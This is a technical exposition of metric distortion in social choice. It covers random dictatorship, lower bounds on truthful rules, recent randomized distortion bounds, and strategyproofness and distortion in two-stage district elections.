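Choosing the dictator at random lowers the distortion from 2n − 1 to just under 3. Random dictatorship is truthful, like every point-voting scheme. Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, proved that its distortion is 3 − 2/n. Feldman, Fiat and Golomb (2015), in *On Voting and Facility Location*, independently proved the bound of 3.

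The bound follows from the inequality for a fixed dictator. Each voter is dictator with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is at most the average of the right-hand side over all voters. The distances d(i, o) add up to SC(o), which gives

expected cost ≤ SC(o) + (2(n − 1)/n)·SC(o) = (3 − 2/n)·SC(o).

The election with one voter halfway between x and y and everyone else at y reaches this bound. Random dictatorship elects x with probability 1/n, so its expected cost is 1 + 2(n − 1)/n. With 100 voters that is 2.98, compared with 199 if the halfway voter is always the dictator.

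Voters who are almost equally close to their top two candidates cause part of this loss. Anshelevich and Postl call a voter α-decisive if their favourite is at most α times as far away as their second choice. If all voters are α-decisive, the distortion is at most 2 + α − 2w/n, where w is the fewest first-place votes held by any candidate with at least one. When a committee elects one of its own members, every voter is at distance 0 from their favourite, so α is 0 and the distortion is below 2.

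Truthfulness here protects only against voters who act alone. Feldman and colleagues show that groups can manipulate random dictatorship. With candidates at −1, 0 and 1 on a line and voters at −0.51 and 0.51, honest voting elects each outer candidate with probability 1/2, and each voter's expected distance from the winner is 1. If both vote for the middle candidate, that distance falls to 0.51.

### Why no truthful lottery on rankings does better

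With three or more candidates, 3 − 2/n is the lowest distortion that a truthful lottery on rankings can guarantee. The proof starts from Gibbard's 1977 theorem that every such lottery is a mixture of unilateral and duple rules.

Gibbard's theorem lets voters value candidates in any way, and it still holds when the values come from distances. Charikar, Haqi and colleagues (2026), in *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching*, prove the corresponding fact for assigning items to people. A mechanism is truthful for all possible distances exactly when no one can raise their own chance of getting one of their top k items by lying, for any k. The same argument works for elections. If a lie raised the chance that one of a voter's top k candidates wins, the voter would gain from it when those k candidates are at distance 1 and all the others at distance 2.

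Now suppose all voters are located at candidate c. A lottery with finite distortion must elect c with certainty, since c's total distance from the voters is zero and every other candidate's is positive. A duple rule can elect only two fixed candidates, so with at least three candidates it fails this requirement for some c, and the mixture cannot contain any duple rules. Each unilateral rule must also elect c when everyone ranks c first. Since such a rule uses only voter i's ballot, it must elect i's first choice however the others vote. The mixture therefore contains only dictatorships, with voter i chosen as dictator with some probability wᵢ.

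Choosing each voter's favorite candidate with equal probability minimizes the worst-case distortion. For any set of probabilities, some voter i has a probability wᵢ of at least 1/n. Suppose this voter is halfway between x and y, at distance 1 from each, and votes for x, while everyone else is at y and any other candidates are far away. Then y has a total cost of 1, and the rule's expected cost is 1 + 2(n − 1)wᵢ, so its distortion is at least 3 − 2/n.

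With two candidates, duple rules are allowed, and a truthful lottery can do better. Suppose a share s of the voters prefers a, and the rule elects a with probability s²/(s² + (1 − s)²). This is the two-candidate case of a rule that Anshelevich and Postl call "proportional to squares". It is truthful because an extra vote always helps the candidate who gets it. If a is the better candidate, the worst case for b has a's supporters at a and b's supporters halfway between a and b. Electing b instead of a then increases the voters' total distance to the winner by 2s/(1 − s) times their total distance to a. Multiplying this factor by b's chance of winning gives 2s(1 − s)/(s² + (1 − s)²), which is never more than 1, so the distortion is at most 2.

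No lottery based on rankings can guarantee a distortion below 2, even with honest voters. Suppose two voters disagree about two candidates. One voter may be located at their favourite and the other halfway between the candidates, but the ballots don't show which voter is which. In either case, the voters' total distance to one candidate is three times their total distance to the other. A deterministic rule can therefore have a distortion of 3, while a coin toss has a distortion of 2. With two candidates, requiring truthfulness doesn't worsen the best guarantee, but adding a third candidate raises the best truthful guarantee from 2 to almost 3.

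### Candidates at known positions

Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules*, credit Feldman and colleagues with the result that no truthful lottery can have distortion below 3. Their actual result is narrower, because in their model the candidates stand at publicly known points that the rule may use. Some rankings then cannot occur; for example, if a, b and c stand on a line in that order, nobody ranks b last. Gibbard's theorem no longer applies, and the lower bounds are weaker.

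When ballots name a single candidate, the distortion of truthful rules in d dimensions has a lower bound of 3 − 2/(d + 1). The proof places d + 1 candidates at distance 2 from one another, with one voter at each. Some candidate z must win with probability at least 1/(d + 1). A voter who is equally far from every candidate except z, and farther from z, could honestly name any of the others. Under a truthful rule, this voter's expected distance from the winner must therefore be the same whichever of them they name. Since only z is at a different distance, z's chance of winning must also stay the same. It therefore doesn't change when the d votes for the other candidates are switched, one at a time, to a single one of them, y. The final ballots are also consistent with d voters at y and one halfway between y and z. The voters' total distance is then 1 from y and 2d + 1 from z, which gives the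 bound.

With full rankings, the corresponding bound is 7/3 in the plane and doesn't rise in higher dimensions. If voters report exact positions, the bound is 2. Random dictatorship guarantees a distortion of at most 3 in all these cases, so these results don't rule out a better truthful lottery when the candidates' positions are known.

Feldman and colleagues found the best truthful rule for voters and candidates on a line, which they call the "spike" mechanism. It orders the votes from left to right and picks one at random, with fixed probabilities that are highest near the middle. For t up to n/2, the probability that it picks one of the leftmost t votes is t/(2(n − t)), and the right half mirrors the left. The mechanism is truthful because these probabilities do not depend on the ballots. A voter whose vote is to the left of the chosen one can change the result only by voting to the right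 of it, which moves the winner further away.

The formula keeps the distortion at 2 in the type of election where random dictatorship does badly. Let t voters stand halfway between x and y, at distance 1 from each, and vote for x on the left, while the other n − t voters stand at y. The voters' total distance is t to y and t + 2(n − t) to x. The formula elects x with probability t/(2(n − t)), which adds t to the expected total distance, so the distortion is 2 for every t up to n/2. Random dictatorship does worst here when t is 1, and electing the median vote does worst when t is n/2. In an example with 10,000 voters, four candidates receive 2,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 3,000 votes from left to right. The spike mechanism elects them with probabilities of about 12%, 21%, 45% and 21%.

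The spike mechanism has a distortion of 2 for any positions on a line, and no truthful lottery does better there, even if voters report exact positions. Electing the median vote is truthful and has a distortion of 3, which is the best possible for truthful deterministic rules, even with exact positions. If voters honestly reported their exact positions, a rule could achieve a distortion of 1. But Feldman and colleagues note that the distortion of truthful deterministic rules grows in proportion to n on some other known spaces, such as a circle.

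### The best rules for honest voters

For deterministic rules on rankings, the tied election with two voters gives a lower bound of 3 on distortion. In 2020, Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a rule that achieves this bound. Kizilkaya and Kempe introduced a simpler one, Plurality Veto, in 2022. Each candidate starts with one point for each voter who ranks them first. The voters then take turns removing a point from their least favorite candidate who still has points. The candidate who loses the last point wins.

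A short argument shows why this works. When voter v removes a point from candidate p, the eventual winner c still has points, so v likes c at least as much as p. The point came from some voter u whose favourite is p. For the best candidate o, this gives

d(v, c) ≤ d(v, p) ≤ d(v, o) + d(o, u) + d(u, p) ≤ d(v, o) + 2d(u, o).

Each voter appears once as v and once as u, so summing over all voters gives SC(c) ≤ 3·SC(o). Plurality Veto is deterministic and has no dictator, so with three or more candidates it is open to manipulation.

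Charikar and Ramakrishnan (2021), in *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice*, disproved the long-standing conjecture that lotteries could achieve a distortion of 2. For each candidate i, they construct distances that favour i. Candidate i is at distance 0 from the voters who rank i first and at distance 1 from everyone else. Every other candidate is 2 units further away than i for voters who prefer i to that candidate, and as far away as i for the rest. In suitably chosen elections, no single lottery does well under every candidate's set of distances. The resulting lower bound on distortion is 2.0261 for three candidates, where it is the exact optimum, and it rises to about 2.1126 as the number of candidates grows.

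The upper bound stayed at 3 until 2024, when Moses Charikar, Prasanna Ramakrishnan, Kangning Wang and Hongxun Wu lowered it to 2.753. Their rule mixes two lotteries. One is the maximal lottery, which is the equilibrium of a game in which two players each name a candidate and a random voter picks their favorite of the two.

*An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, August 2026) lowered the bound to 5/2, and Ye independently proved the same bound. Frank's rule uses the maximal lottery half the time and a new lottery, Integrated Veto, the other half. In Integrated Veto, each candidate starts with a score equal to their share of first-place votes, and all voters simultaneously and gradually lower the score of the remaining candidate they like least. A candidate's chance of winning is proportional to their average score over the process.

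The two lotteries do badly in different elections. For any set I of candidates, take the member whom the most voters rank above everyone outside I, and let q be the share of voters who do not rank that member above everyone outside I. A lottery's loss is its chance of electing someone outside I, with each such candidate weighted by the share of voters who prefer every member of I to that candidate. If the loss is at most λq for every set, the distortion is at most 1 + 2λ. The loss is at most q² for Integrated Veto and at most the smaller of q and 1/2 for the maximal lottery. Either bound alone requires λ = 1, which gives a distortion bound of 3. The average of the two bounds is at most ¾q, which lowers the distortion bound to 5/2.

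Two improvements followed within months. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, changed the game behind the maximal lottery so that one player gets a random number of draws from the lottery against a single challenger. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, generalized the game further and lowered the distortion to 2.1248, and Charikar and colleagues put the record at 2.1246 in November. Shah obtained the proofs using the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cai and colleagues credit that model and the later GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas of their analysis. Cai and colleagues also show that their family of rules cannot achieve a distortion below 2.1232, so closing the remaining gap of about 0.012 may take a different kind of rule.

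These lotteries often spread probability over many candidates, which makes them hard to explain and audit. In *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) prove that some lottery over two candidates always has distortion below 3, although the improvement they prove is extremely small. No rule that randomizes over two candidates can guarantee distortion below 7/3.

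### The size of the gap

| Rules on rankings | Best distortion with honest ballots | Best distortion if truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, two candidates | 3 | 3 |
| Deterministic, three or more candidates | 3 | 2n − 1 |
| Lottery, two candidates | 2 | 2 |
| Lottery, many candidates | between 2.1126 and 2.1246 | 3 − 2/n |
| Deterministic, candidates at known points on a line | 3 | 3 |
| Lottery, candidates at known points on a line | 2 | 2 |

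Requiring truthfulness raises the best distortion guarantee by a factor of about 1.4 for lotteries with many voters and candidates, and by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of voters for deterministic rules.

Under the maximal lottery rule, a voter can gain by lying. Suppose voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c, voter 2 ranks them b, c, a, and voter 3 ranks them c, b, a. Candidate b beats each of the others by two votes to one and wins with certainty. If voter 3 instead claims to rank them c, a, b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and each candidate wins with probability 1/3. If voter 3 is at distance 1 from c, 2.9 from b and 3 from a, the lie lowers their expected distance to the winner from 2.9 to 2.3.

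Random dictatorship prevents such lies by ignoring everything below first place, which is also why its distortion is so high. Seddighin and Seddighin describe an election in which every voter has a different favourite and all of them rank z second. If z is at the centre of a star, with each voter 1 unit out along their own arm and that voter's favourite 1 unit further, the voters' distances to z sum to n, while their distances to any other candidate sum to 3n − 2. Any rule that elects only first choices therefore picks a candidate whose total distance is 3 − 2/n times the minimum, even if the rule has the full rankings.

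Requiring truthfulness raises the lowest achievable distortion even when ballots name only one candidate. In *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, Kempe (2019) gives a lottery for such ballots with a distortion of 3 − 2/m for m candidates, the best possible if voters are honest. It uses random dictatorship with probability (m − 2)/(m − 1) and another lottery otherwise. With three candidates and 1,000 voters, it guarantees a distortion of about 2.33, compared with 2.998 for random dictatorship, so Kempe's lottery cannot be truthful.

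### Matching people to items

A related problem is to give each of n people one of n items so that the total distance between people and their items is small. In serial dictatorship, people take turns choosing their favourite remaining item, which is truthful whether the order is fixed or random. Anshelevich and colleagues listed the best achievable distortion for this problem as an open question. Charikar and colleagues prove that every truthful mechanism has a distortion of at least 2 to a power of order √(log n), which grows faster than any power of log n but slower than any power of n. The previous lower bound, of order log n, didn't rely on truthfulness. They also find a mechanism with distortion of order n^0.79, but it isn't guaranteed to be truthful. Serial dictatorship in random order has distortion close to order n. Because the new lower bound is far below n^0.79, it doesn't yet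 prove that requiring truthfulness increases the distortion randomized mechanisms can achieve. The requirement does increase distortion for deterministic mechanisms, at least for those that never leave an exchange unmade that would help someone and hurt nobody. If they are truthful, their distortion is at least 2ⁿ − 1, whereas a deterministic mechanism that needn't be truthful can achieve order n^0.79 up to logarithmic factors. Serial dictatorship reaches 2ⁿ − 1 when people stand at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, and the items are at the same points except that the first is just to the left of 0. The person at 1 takes the item at 2, the person at 2 takes the one at 4, and so on, until the last person is left with the item near 0.

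## How a second stage changes a voter's incentives

A voter cares about who wins the election, so her district's representative matters to her only through its effect on the second stage's outcome. The second stage might make a lie inside the district pointless, or it might reward a lie that would be useless if the district voted alone. A voting rule with finite distortion can't rely on the second stage to make every lie inside the district pointless. Even when each stage is strategyproof on its own, lies that help only because of the second stage can remain.

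### The first stage must be strategyproof

Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2023) argue that a strategyproof two-stage mechanism needs a strategyproof in-district rule. If there is only one district, the second stage has only one candidate to choose from, so the in-district rule decides the election. Any voter who could gain by lying under that rule could then gain by lying in the two-stage election too.

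This argument covers mechanisms that must work for any number of districts, including one. A mechanism built for exactly three districts could in principle let voters manipulate their own district's result without benefiting from it. For example, the second stage might ignore the representatives and always elect the same candidate. No lie could then affect the winner, but the distortion would be infinite. In their earlier paper on locating a facility on a line, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris prove that no mechanism of this kind has finite distortion.

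The proof supposes that a voter at x can change her district's representative from z to y, which is closer to her, by reporting a false position x′. It then considers an election in which all k districts are copies of this one. By locality, every district sends z to the second stage. The second stage also receives z from every district when all voters are located at z, and finite distortion requires z to win that election. So z also wins the election with copied districts.

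We now change the report from x to x′ in one copy after another. Each change comes from a voter at x, so in a strategyproof mechanism it cannot bring the winner closer to x. After k changes, the winner is therefore no closer to x than z is. But every district now sends y, so y wins, which is a contradiction because y is closer to x than z is.

Suppose candidates stand at 0 and 1, and each of three districts has one voter at 0.4 and one at 0.7. Each district chooses the candidate with the lower total distance to its voters, and the candidate chosen by more districts wins. The total distance in each district is 1.1 to the candidate at 0 and 0.9 to the candidate at 1, so all three choose the candidate at 1. If a voter at 0.4 claims to be at 0, the reported totals become 0.7 and 1.3, and her district chooses the candidate at 0. One such lie doesn't change the winner, but a second one in another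 district does. A voter at 0.4 therefore gains by lying whenever exactly one of the other districts chooses the candidate at 0.

The copying argument works for any deterministic mechanism that elects a candidate whenever every district sends that candidate. It doesn't use distances, so it also applies to unrestricted preferences. It implies that, with three or more candidates, no such mechanism is strategyproof if districts choose their representatives by plurality or by total score, whatever the second stage does.

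### Two strategyproof stages can still reward lies

A strategyproof first stage does not make the whole mechanism strategyproof. The plurality election with three voters and candidates a, b and c, described at the start, is also a two-stage mechanism with one-voter districts. Each district sends its voter's favourite, and the candidate with the most districts wins. No voter can get a representative she likes better by lying, but voter 3 gets a final winner she likes better by sending b instead of c.

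Plurality can itself be manipulated, so one might also require the second stage to be strategyproof when the representatives are its voters. No representative could then get a winner closer to their own position by misreporting it. But voters can still gain by lying in the two-stage process as a whole.

Let candidates a, c and b stand at 0, 1.1 and 2 on a line. There are three one-voter districts, and each sends its voter's favourite. The representatives then hold a majority vote between a and b, each voting for whichever is closer to their own position. The first stage is strategyproof because each district's only voter gets her favourite as representative. The second stage is strategyproof because it is a majority vote between two candidates. Consider a voter at 0.9:

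| | Distance to a | Distance to c | Distance to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Candidate c | 1.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The voter's favourite is c. If she reports this honestly, c becomes a representative and votes for b. If the other two representatives are a and b, then b wins, at distance 1.1 from the voter. If she names a instead, a wins, at distance 0.9. She gains because she prefers a to b while c prefers b to a, and only that comparison matters in the second stage.

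This rule has unbounded distortion because c can never win. The example therefore shows only that two strategyproof stages don't guarantee a strategyproof whole.

A different second stage gives an example with low distortion. Keep the same three candidates, but let there be two one-voter districts. The first district's representative wins, except that b wins if the first district sends c and the second sends b. No representative can gain by misreporting:

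- In the first district, a and b each win by reporting honestly. If c faces b, the only possible winners are a and b, and c is closer to b.
- The second district's report matters only when the first sends c. Reporting b then elects b, and any other report elects c. Candidate b prefers b, while a and c prefer c, so honesty is best for all three.

A voter at 0.9 in the first district still gains by naming a when the second district sends b. The winner is always the favourite of one of the two voters, so the 2n − 1 bound for dictatorships applies and the distortion is at most 3.

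In both examples, naming candidate c would be best for a voter located exactly at c, but not for every voter whose favourite is c. The whole mechanism is strategyproof only if honesty is best for all of these voters. Order-statistic mechanisms on a line meet this requirement. *Settling the Distortion of Distributed Facility Location* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2023) proves this for the case where any point can be chosen.

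### Replacing the stages with a single step

In the mechanisms discussed so far, voters report once and fixed rules then determine the outcome. Other procedures, such as runoffs, let voters act again at a later stage. One might hope that several rounds could achieve something no strategyproof single vote can.

Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies to all "game forms", meaning any rules that make an outcome depend on what the participants do. In a procedure with several stages, a strategy is a complete plan for what to do at each stage, given everything the voter has seen by then. Vlek notes in *Allan Gibbard* (2009) that any procedure without chance in which people choose such plans is a game form. A plan is dominant for a voter if, whatever plans the others follow, no other plan gives her a better outcome. Gibbard proved that if there are at least three possible outcomes and every voter always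 has a dominant plan, then one voter can force any of those outcomes.

Suppose voter 1 strikes out one of three candidates and voter 2 then picks one of the other two. Voter 2's dominant plan is to pick whichever remaining candidate she prefers. Voter 1, who ranks the candidates a, b, c, has no dominant plan. If voter 2 ranks them b, a, c, voter 1 should strike out b, so that a wins. If voter 2 ranks them c, b, a, striking out b would elect c, so voter 1 should strike out c to get b.

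When every voter does have a dominant plan, a one-step strategyproof rule can produce the same outcomes. This is the revelation principle, and Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, give a short general proof. Let g(s₁, …, sₙ) be the winner when the voters follow plans s₁ to sₙ, and let σᵢ(vᵢ) be a dominant plan for voter i when her true values are vᵢ. The new rule asks the voters for their values and carries out the corresponding plans for them:

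h(v₁, …, vₙ) = g( σ₁(v₁), …, σₙ(vₙ) ).

If voter i falsely reports vᵢ′, the rule carries out σᵢ(vᵢ′) for her instead of σᵢ(vᵢ). She could have followed that plan in the original procedure, but it would never have given her a better outcome, because σᵢ(vᵢ) is dominant. Reporting honestly is therefore always best under h, and honest reports elect the same winner as the original procedure. The same proof works for lotteries if expected values replace values.

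The principle guarantees that honesty is a dominant strategy, but not that it is the only one. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a two-person procedure in whose one-step version a certain lie is also dominant for each person. If both tell that lie, they get an outcome the original procedure was designed to avoid, and a different outcome would help someone and hurt nobody. This can happen because the one-step version leaves out some of the plans available in the original, so a lie that did worse than honesty only against those plans now does equally well.

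The problem cannot arise if voters are never indifferent between two candidates. Whatever everyone else does, a voter's dominant plans are all equally good for her, so without indifference they all lead to the same winner.

Splitting a strategyproof rule into stages can also leave voters without dominant strategies. Suppose three voters choose among candidates at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Electing the median voter's favourite in one step is strategyproof. A staged version starts at 0 and holds a majority vote on whether to move to 1. If that vote passes, a second vote decides whether to move to 2. The staged version elects the same candidate if every voter votes to keep moving until they reach their own favourite.

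A voter at 0.6 likes the candidate at 1 most and the candidate at 2 least. If the other two voters disagree in the first vote but would both vote to move on in the second, she should vote to stop at 0, because moving on would elect the candidate at 2. If the other two would disagree in both votes, she should vote to move on in the first and stop in the second, which elects the candidate at 1. She therefore has no dominant plan. In the first case, one of the other voters votes to stop at 0 but would vote to move on from 1, which doesn't match the preferences of a voter at any position on the line. But a dominant plan must be best even against such behaviour. In the one-step version, voters report positions on the line, so nobody can submit that combination of votes.

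### What stages can and cannot add

By the revelation principle, a multi-stage procedure in which every voter has a dominant strategy can't have lower distortion than the best one-step strategyproof rule, however many rounds it has.

Locality restricts the available rules further. Suppose nine voters choose between candidates a and b in three districts of three. An ordinary majority vote is strategyproof, but no two-stage mechanism can reproduce it. A district may have zero, one, two or three supporters of a, but it can send only a or b, so at least two of these four cases must lead to the same representative. The other six voters may be split so that a has an overall majority in one of those two cases but not the other. The second stage receives the same three names in both cases, so it must elect the same winner, while an ordinary majority vote would not. Holding a majority vote in each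 district and then another among the representatives is strategyproof, but it can elect a candidate whom only four of the nine voters support.

Stages can achieve more under weaker incentive standards. In the procedure where voter 1 strikes out a candidate, suppose voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c, voter 2 ranks them c, b, a, and each knows the other's ranking. Voter 1 strikes out c, and voter 2 picks b. Both get their second choice, whereas a dictatorship would give one of them their last choice. But this outcome depends on voter 1 correctly predicting voter 2's choice.

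Dasgupta and colleagues show that asking people directly for their preferences is no longer enough when the standard is Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. If the standard is based on expected utility, they add, the designer has to know what people believe about one another's preferences, and the procedure will usually depend on those beliefs. Procedures that let voters bargain also rely on standards weaker than dominant strategies.

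A later stage can also help by bringing in new information. The proof of the revelation principle assumes that a voter can copy the strategy of someone with different preferences and get the same result. If a later stage checks reports against evidence, it may expose the copying, and the proof no longer applies.

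## Deterministic district votes with unrestricted preferences

Districts cause the greatest losses when voters may value candidates in any way and neither stage uses chance. Suppose each voter's values sum to 1. Each of the k districts has λ voters unless stated otherwise. If voters are honest, simple mechanisms achieve distortion of order km when districts use exact values and km² when they use only rankings. Requiring strategyproofness raises the order to nm, which is no worse than for a strategyproof single vote without districts.

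### Plurality among the representatives

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues studied mechanisms that elect the candidate who represents the most districts. If each district picks its representative by range voting with honest scores, the distortion is at most 1 + km/2. To see why, let a be the winner and b the best candidate, and look at b's total value in each district:

- Where a won, b's total is at most a's. The totals of all m candidates add up to λ, so a's total, the highest, is at least λ/m.
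- Where b won, b's total is at most λ.
- Where some other candidate won, that candidate's total is at least b's. Together they have at most λ, so b has at most λ/2.

Since b won no more districts than a, b's welfare exceeds a's by at most kλ/2. Dividing by λ/m gives the km/2 in the bound.

In the worst case, every district elects a different candidate and a wins the tie. Voters in a's district are almost indifferent among all the candidates, and those in b's district value only b. Voters in the other districts give just over half their value to their own district's representative and just under half to b. With 10 districts of 100 voters and 20 candidates, a has a welfare of about 5 and b about 505, so the ratio is 101. b nearly won eight more districts, but that information doesn't reach the second stage. If a instead wins two nearly indifferent districts, no tie-break is needed and the ratio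 falls only by about half.

If the districts use plurality too, the distortion is at most 1 + 3km²/4. A candidate can now win a district with only λ/m first places, each worth as little as 1/m, so a's total may be only λ/m². In a district that sends someone other than a or b, b's total can be as high as 3λ/4, since half the voters may give b their full value and the other half just under half of theirs. With the same numbers of voters, districts and candidates, the worst ratio is 3,001.

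The same paper has a theorem for any first-stage rule. If the rule has a distortion of γ in a single vote, using it in the districts gives a distortion of at most γ + γ²km/(γ + 1). For plurality, γ is of order m², so the theorem gives a bound of order km³. This bound is loose because the theorem allows for the winner's total in a district to be m² times smaller than the average candidate's, whereas under plurality it can be at most m times smaller.

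The distortion can reach the two exact bounds only if there are at least as many candidates as districts. With more districts than candidates, the winner must represent at least k/m districts, which raises the winner's guaranteed welfare. The distortion is then at most 1 + m²/2 with range voting in the districts and 1 + 3m³/4 with plurality, however many districts there are.

### Unequal districts and redrawn boundaries

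Giving small districts the same weight as large ones makes the losses worse. Suppose one district has a single voter, the other has n − 1, and the tie between their representatives goes to the single-voter district. Even with honest range voting in both districts, the worst ratio is m(n − 1) + 1, the same as under a dictatorship.

Weights can have a similar effect. A district with more than half the total weight always decides the election. If it has 50 of 1,000 voters and there are five candidates, the distortion can reach 96 under range voting.

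Redrawing the boundaries doesn't always help. In an example adapted from the same paper, three of six voters value candidate c at 0.66 and b at 0.34, and the other three value d at 0.66 and b at 0.34. Candidate b has the highest welfare, at 2.04, and c and d have 1.98 each. If the voters are split into two districts of three, each district contains at least two voters with the same favourite. That favourite's total in the district is at least 1.32 and b's is 1.02, so b loses both districts under range voting however the voters are divided. The welfare loss here is small, but Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that such electorates exist for any number of districts from two upwards.

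Deciding whether some division into equal districts would elect the best candidate is also NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Under plurality, by contrast, a fast algorithm can always find equal districts that elect the candidate who would win a single plurality vote.

Typical losses may be much smaller than the worst case. In simulations with real ratings of eight jokes, the same researchers repeatedly drew 100 raters and divided them into districts at random. Plurality's average distortion was 3.71% higher with five districts, and 6.44% higher with 25, than in a single election without districts. When they kept the worst of 100 random divisions, the average distortion with two districts was about 5, compared with 1.05 without districts. The worst-case distortion for plurality with eight candidates and two equal districts is 97.

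### Other second-stage rules

Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris show that replacing plurality in the second stage with another deterministic rule cannot reduce these losses below order km if the first-stage rule is unanimous. A first-stage rule is unanimous if a district whose voters all have the same favourite must send that candidate.

Suppose the districts send k different candidates, a₁ to aₖ. Whatever the second-stage rule is, it must pick one of them, say a₁. Now let the voters have these values:

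- In the first district, everyone is almost indifferent but slightly prefers a₁, who is worth about 1/m to each of them.
- In every other district, everyone gives just over half their value to their own representative and just under half to the same candidate x.

Unanimity forces the districts to send a₁ to aₖ, so a₁ wins with a welfare of about λ/m. Candidate x has a welfare of about λ/m + (k − 1)λ/2, so the ratio is about 1 + (k − 1)m/2. The second stage receives only the representatives' names, which are the same whichever district is nearly indifferent. The construction can therefore make the winner's district the nearly indifferent one, whichever representative the rule picks. It requires more candidates than districts because it uses k representatives and x.

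Allowing the second stage to elect a candidate who represents no district would not help, because voters might each value only their own district's representative. Candidates who represent no district would then have zero welfare.

This proof relies on unanimity. Without it, a district rule with access to its voters' exact values could choose x instead of their favourite while barely reducing their welfare, and x would win if enough districts did the same. For first-stage rules that need not be unanimous, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris prove only a lower bound of order √k.

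For example, suppose there are 100 districts, and each voter gives half their value to a favourite and 1/20 to each of ten other candidates. Voters in the same district share a favourite, each district has a different one, and the ten other candidates are the same everywhere. If every district sends its favourite, the winner has a welfare of λ/2, while each of the ten has 5λ, ten times as much. If some district sends one of the ten instead, then in an election where every district is a copy of that one, the winner is worth 1/20 to every voter and the favourite 1/2, so the favourite has ten times the winner's welfare.

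### When districts have only rankings

No deterministic mechanism that uses only rankings achieves distortion of lower order than km², even if its first-stage rule is not unanimous. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris first show that a district's representative must be the favourite of at least one voter in the district. Suppose a district chooses a candidate who is nobody's favourite. If every district is a copy of this one, that candidate wins. But the voters may value only their favourites, in which case the winner's welfare is zero and the distortion is infinite.

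The proof then uses a "divided district", in which the voters form m/2 groups of equal size, each with a different favourite. The representative must be one of these favourites, so only 2λ/m voters rank the representative first. The rankings don't show how much those voters care.

If the representative y of a divided district wins against k − 1 other representatives, the welfare loss can be very large. Let the voters who rank y first be indifferent among all the candidates, and let the rest of the district value only their own favourites. Then y's welfare is 2λ/m². In every other district, let all voters rank their own representative first and x second, and divide their value equally between the two. Those voters give x a total of (k − 1)λ/2, so the ratio of x's welfare to y's is about 1 + (k − 1)m²/4.

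A good mechanism must therefore never elect the representative of a divided district when all the representatives are different. The rest of the proof shows that it can't always avoid this. Take two districts of 100 voters each and eight candidates: p, q, r₁ to r₅, and x. In a divided district, four candidates are each ranked first by 25 voters. Suppose the second stage elects p when p represents the first district and q the second.

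1. Divide the first district among p, r₁, r₂ and r₃. If it sends p, then p can win from a divided district. So it must send one of the others, say r₁.
2. Now let the first district send r₁ and the second send q. If r₁ wins, the winner again comes from a divided district. So q must win.
3. Divide the second district among q, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If it sends q, then q can win against r₁ from a divided district. So it must send one of the others, say r₂.
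4. The representatives are now r₁ and r₂, and both come from divided districts. Whichever of them the second stage elects, the mechanism has made the choice it had to avoid.

Once a bad choice occurs, we can fill the other district with voters who all rank its representative first and x second. The winner then has welfare of about 3.1 and x has about 53.1, so the distortion is at least 17.

With more districts, the argument repeats this replacement one representative at a time. Each step divides the current winner's district among that winner and candidates who have not yet become representatives. After at most k steps, every representative comes from a divided district. The published version requires about four times as many candidates as districts, so that there are enough new candidates for every step. With at least that many candidates, plurality in both stages is optimal up to a constant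 factor.

### The strategyproof mechanism is a dictatorship

The mechanisms that achieve distortion of order km and km² rely on honest voters, because with three or more candidates voters can manipulate range voting and plurality inside their districts. A strategyproof two-stage mechanism is itself a strategyproof voting rule, so Bhaskar and Ghosh's lower bound of order nm for a single vote also applies to it, even if the districts collect exact values.

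Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris match this bound with a mechanism called First-of-First. Each district chooses its first voter's favourite as its representative, and the first district's representative wins.

The first voter in the first district always gets their favourite, and nobody else's report affects the result, so no one can gain by lying. The distortion is the same as for a dictatorship in a single vote, m(n − 1) + 1, which is of order nm.

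First-of-First is a dictatorship that elects the favourite of one voter in the first district and ignores everyone else. With three or more candidates, every other deterministic strategyproof mechanism with finite distortion also has a dictator, just as in a single-stage vote. Such a rule uses only the dictator's favourite, which passes through both stages unchanged, so dividing the voters into districts causes no additional loss.

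Holding a plurality vote among the first voters of all the districts would give more people a say, but it wouldn't be strategyproof and wouldn't help much in the worst case. With 1,000 voters, ten districts and five candidates, two nearly indifferent first voters could elect a candidate whom nobody else values at all. If the 990 voters without a say all value only one other candidate, the loss is a factor of almost 2,500.

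With two candidates, taking a majority vote in each district and then another among the representatives is strategyproof. Its distortion is at most 7 for any number of voters and districts, compared with 3 for a single majority vote.

### Comparing the orders

The table gives the distortion for 1,000 voters in ten equal districts with five candidates. The last column gives the exact worst case for each mechanism, calculated above. The orders are growth rates, so substituting these numbers into them doesn't give the actual distortion.

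| Mechanism | Order | Value of the order | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting in districts, then plurality | km | 50 | 13.5 |
| Plurality in districts, then plurality | km² | 250 | 94.75 |
| First-of-First | nm | 5,000 | 4,996 |

This example has more districts than candidates, so the winner under either plurality mechanism must represent at least two districts. That is why the first two worst cases are below the general bounds of 26 and 188.5. The lower-bound proofs for other second-stage rules don't cover this example because they require more candidates.

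The ratio of nm to km is λ, the number of voters in a district. The ratio of nm to km² is λ/m, so when each district has many more voters than there are candidates, strategyproofness greatly increases distortion even for mechanisms that use only rankings.

When λ is smaller than m, however, nm is smaller than km². This is consistent with the lower bound of order km² for deterministic mechanisms that use only rankings, such as First-of-First. The proof of that bound uses divided districts, which need at least one voter in each of their m/2 groups, so it applies only if λ is at least m/2. In that case, nm is at least km²/2, and First-of-First can't improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

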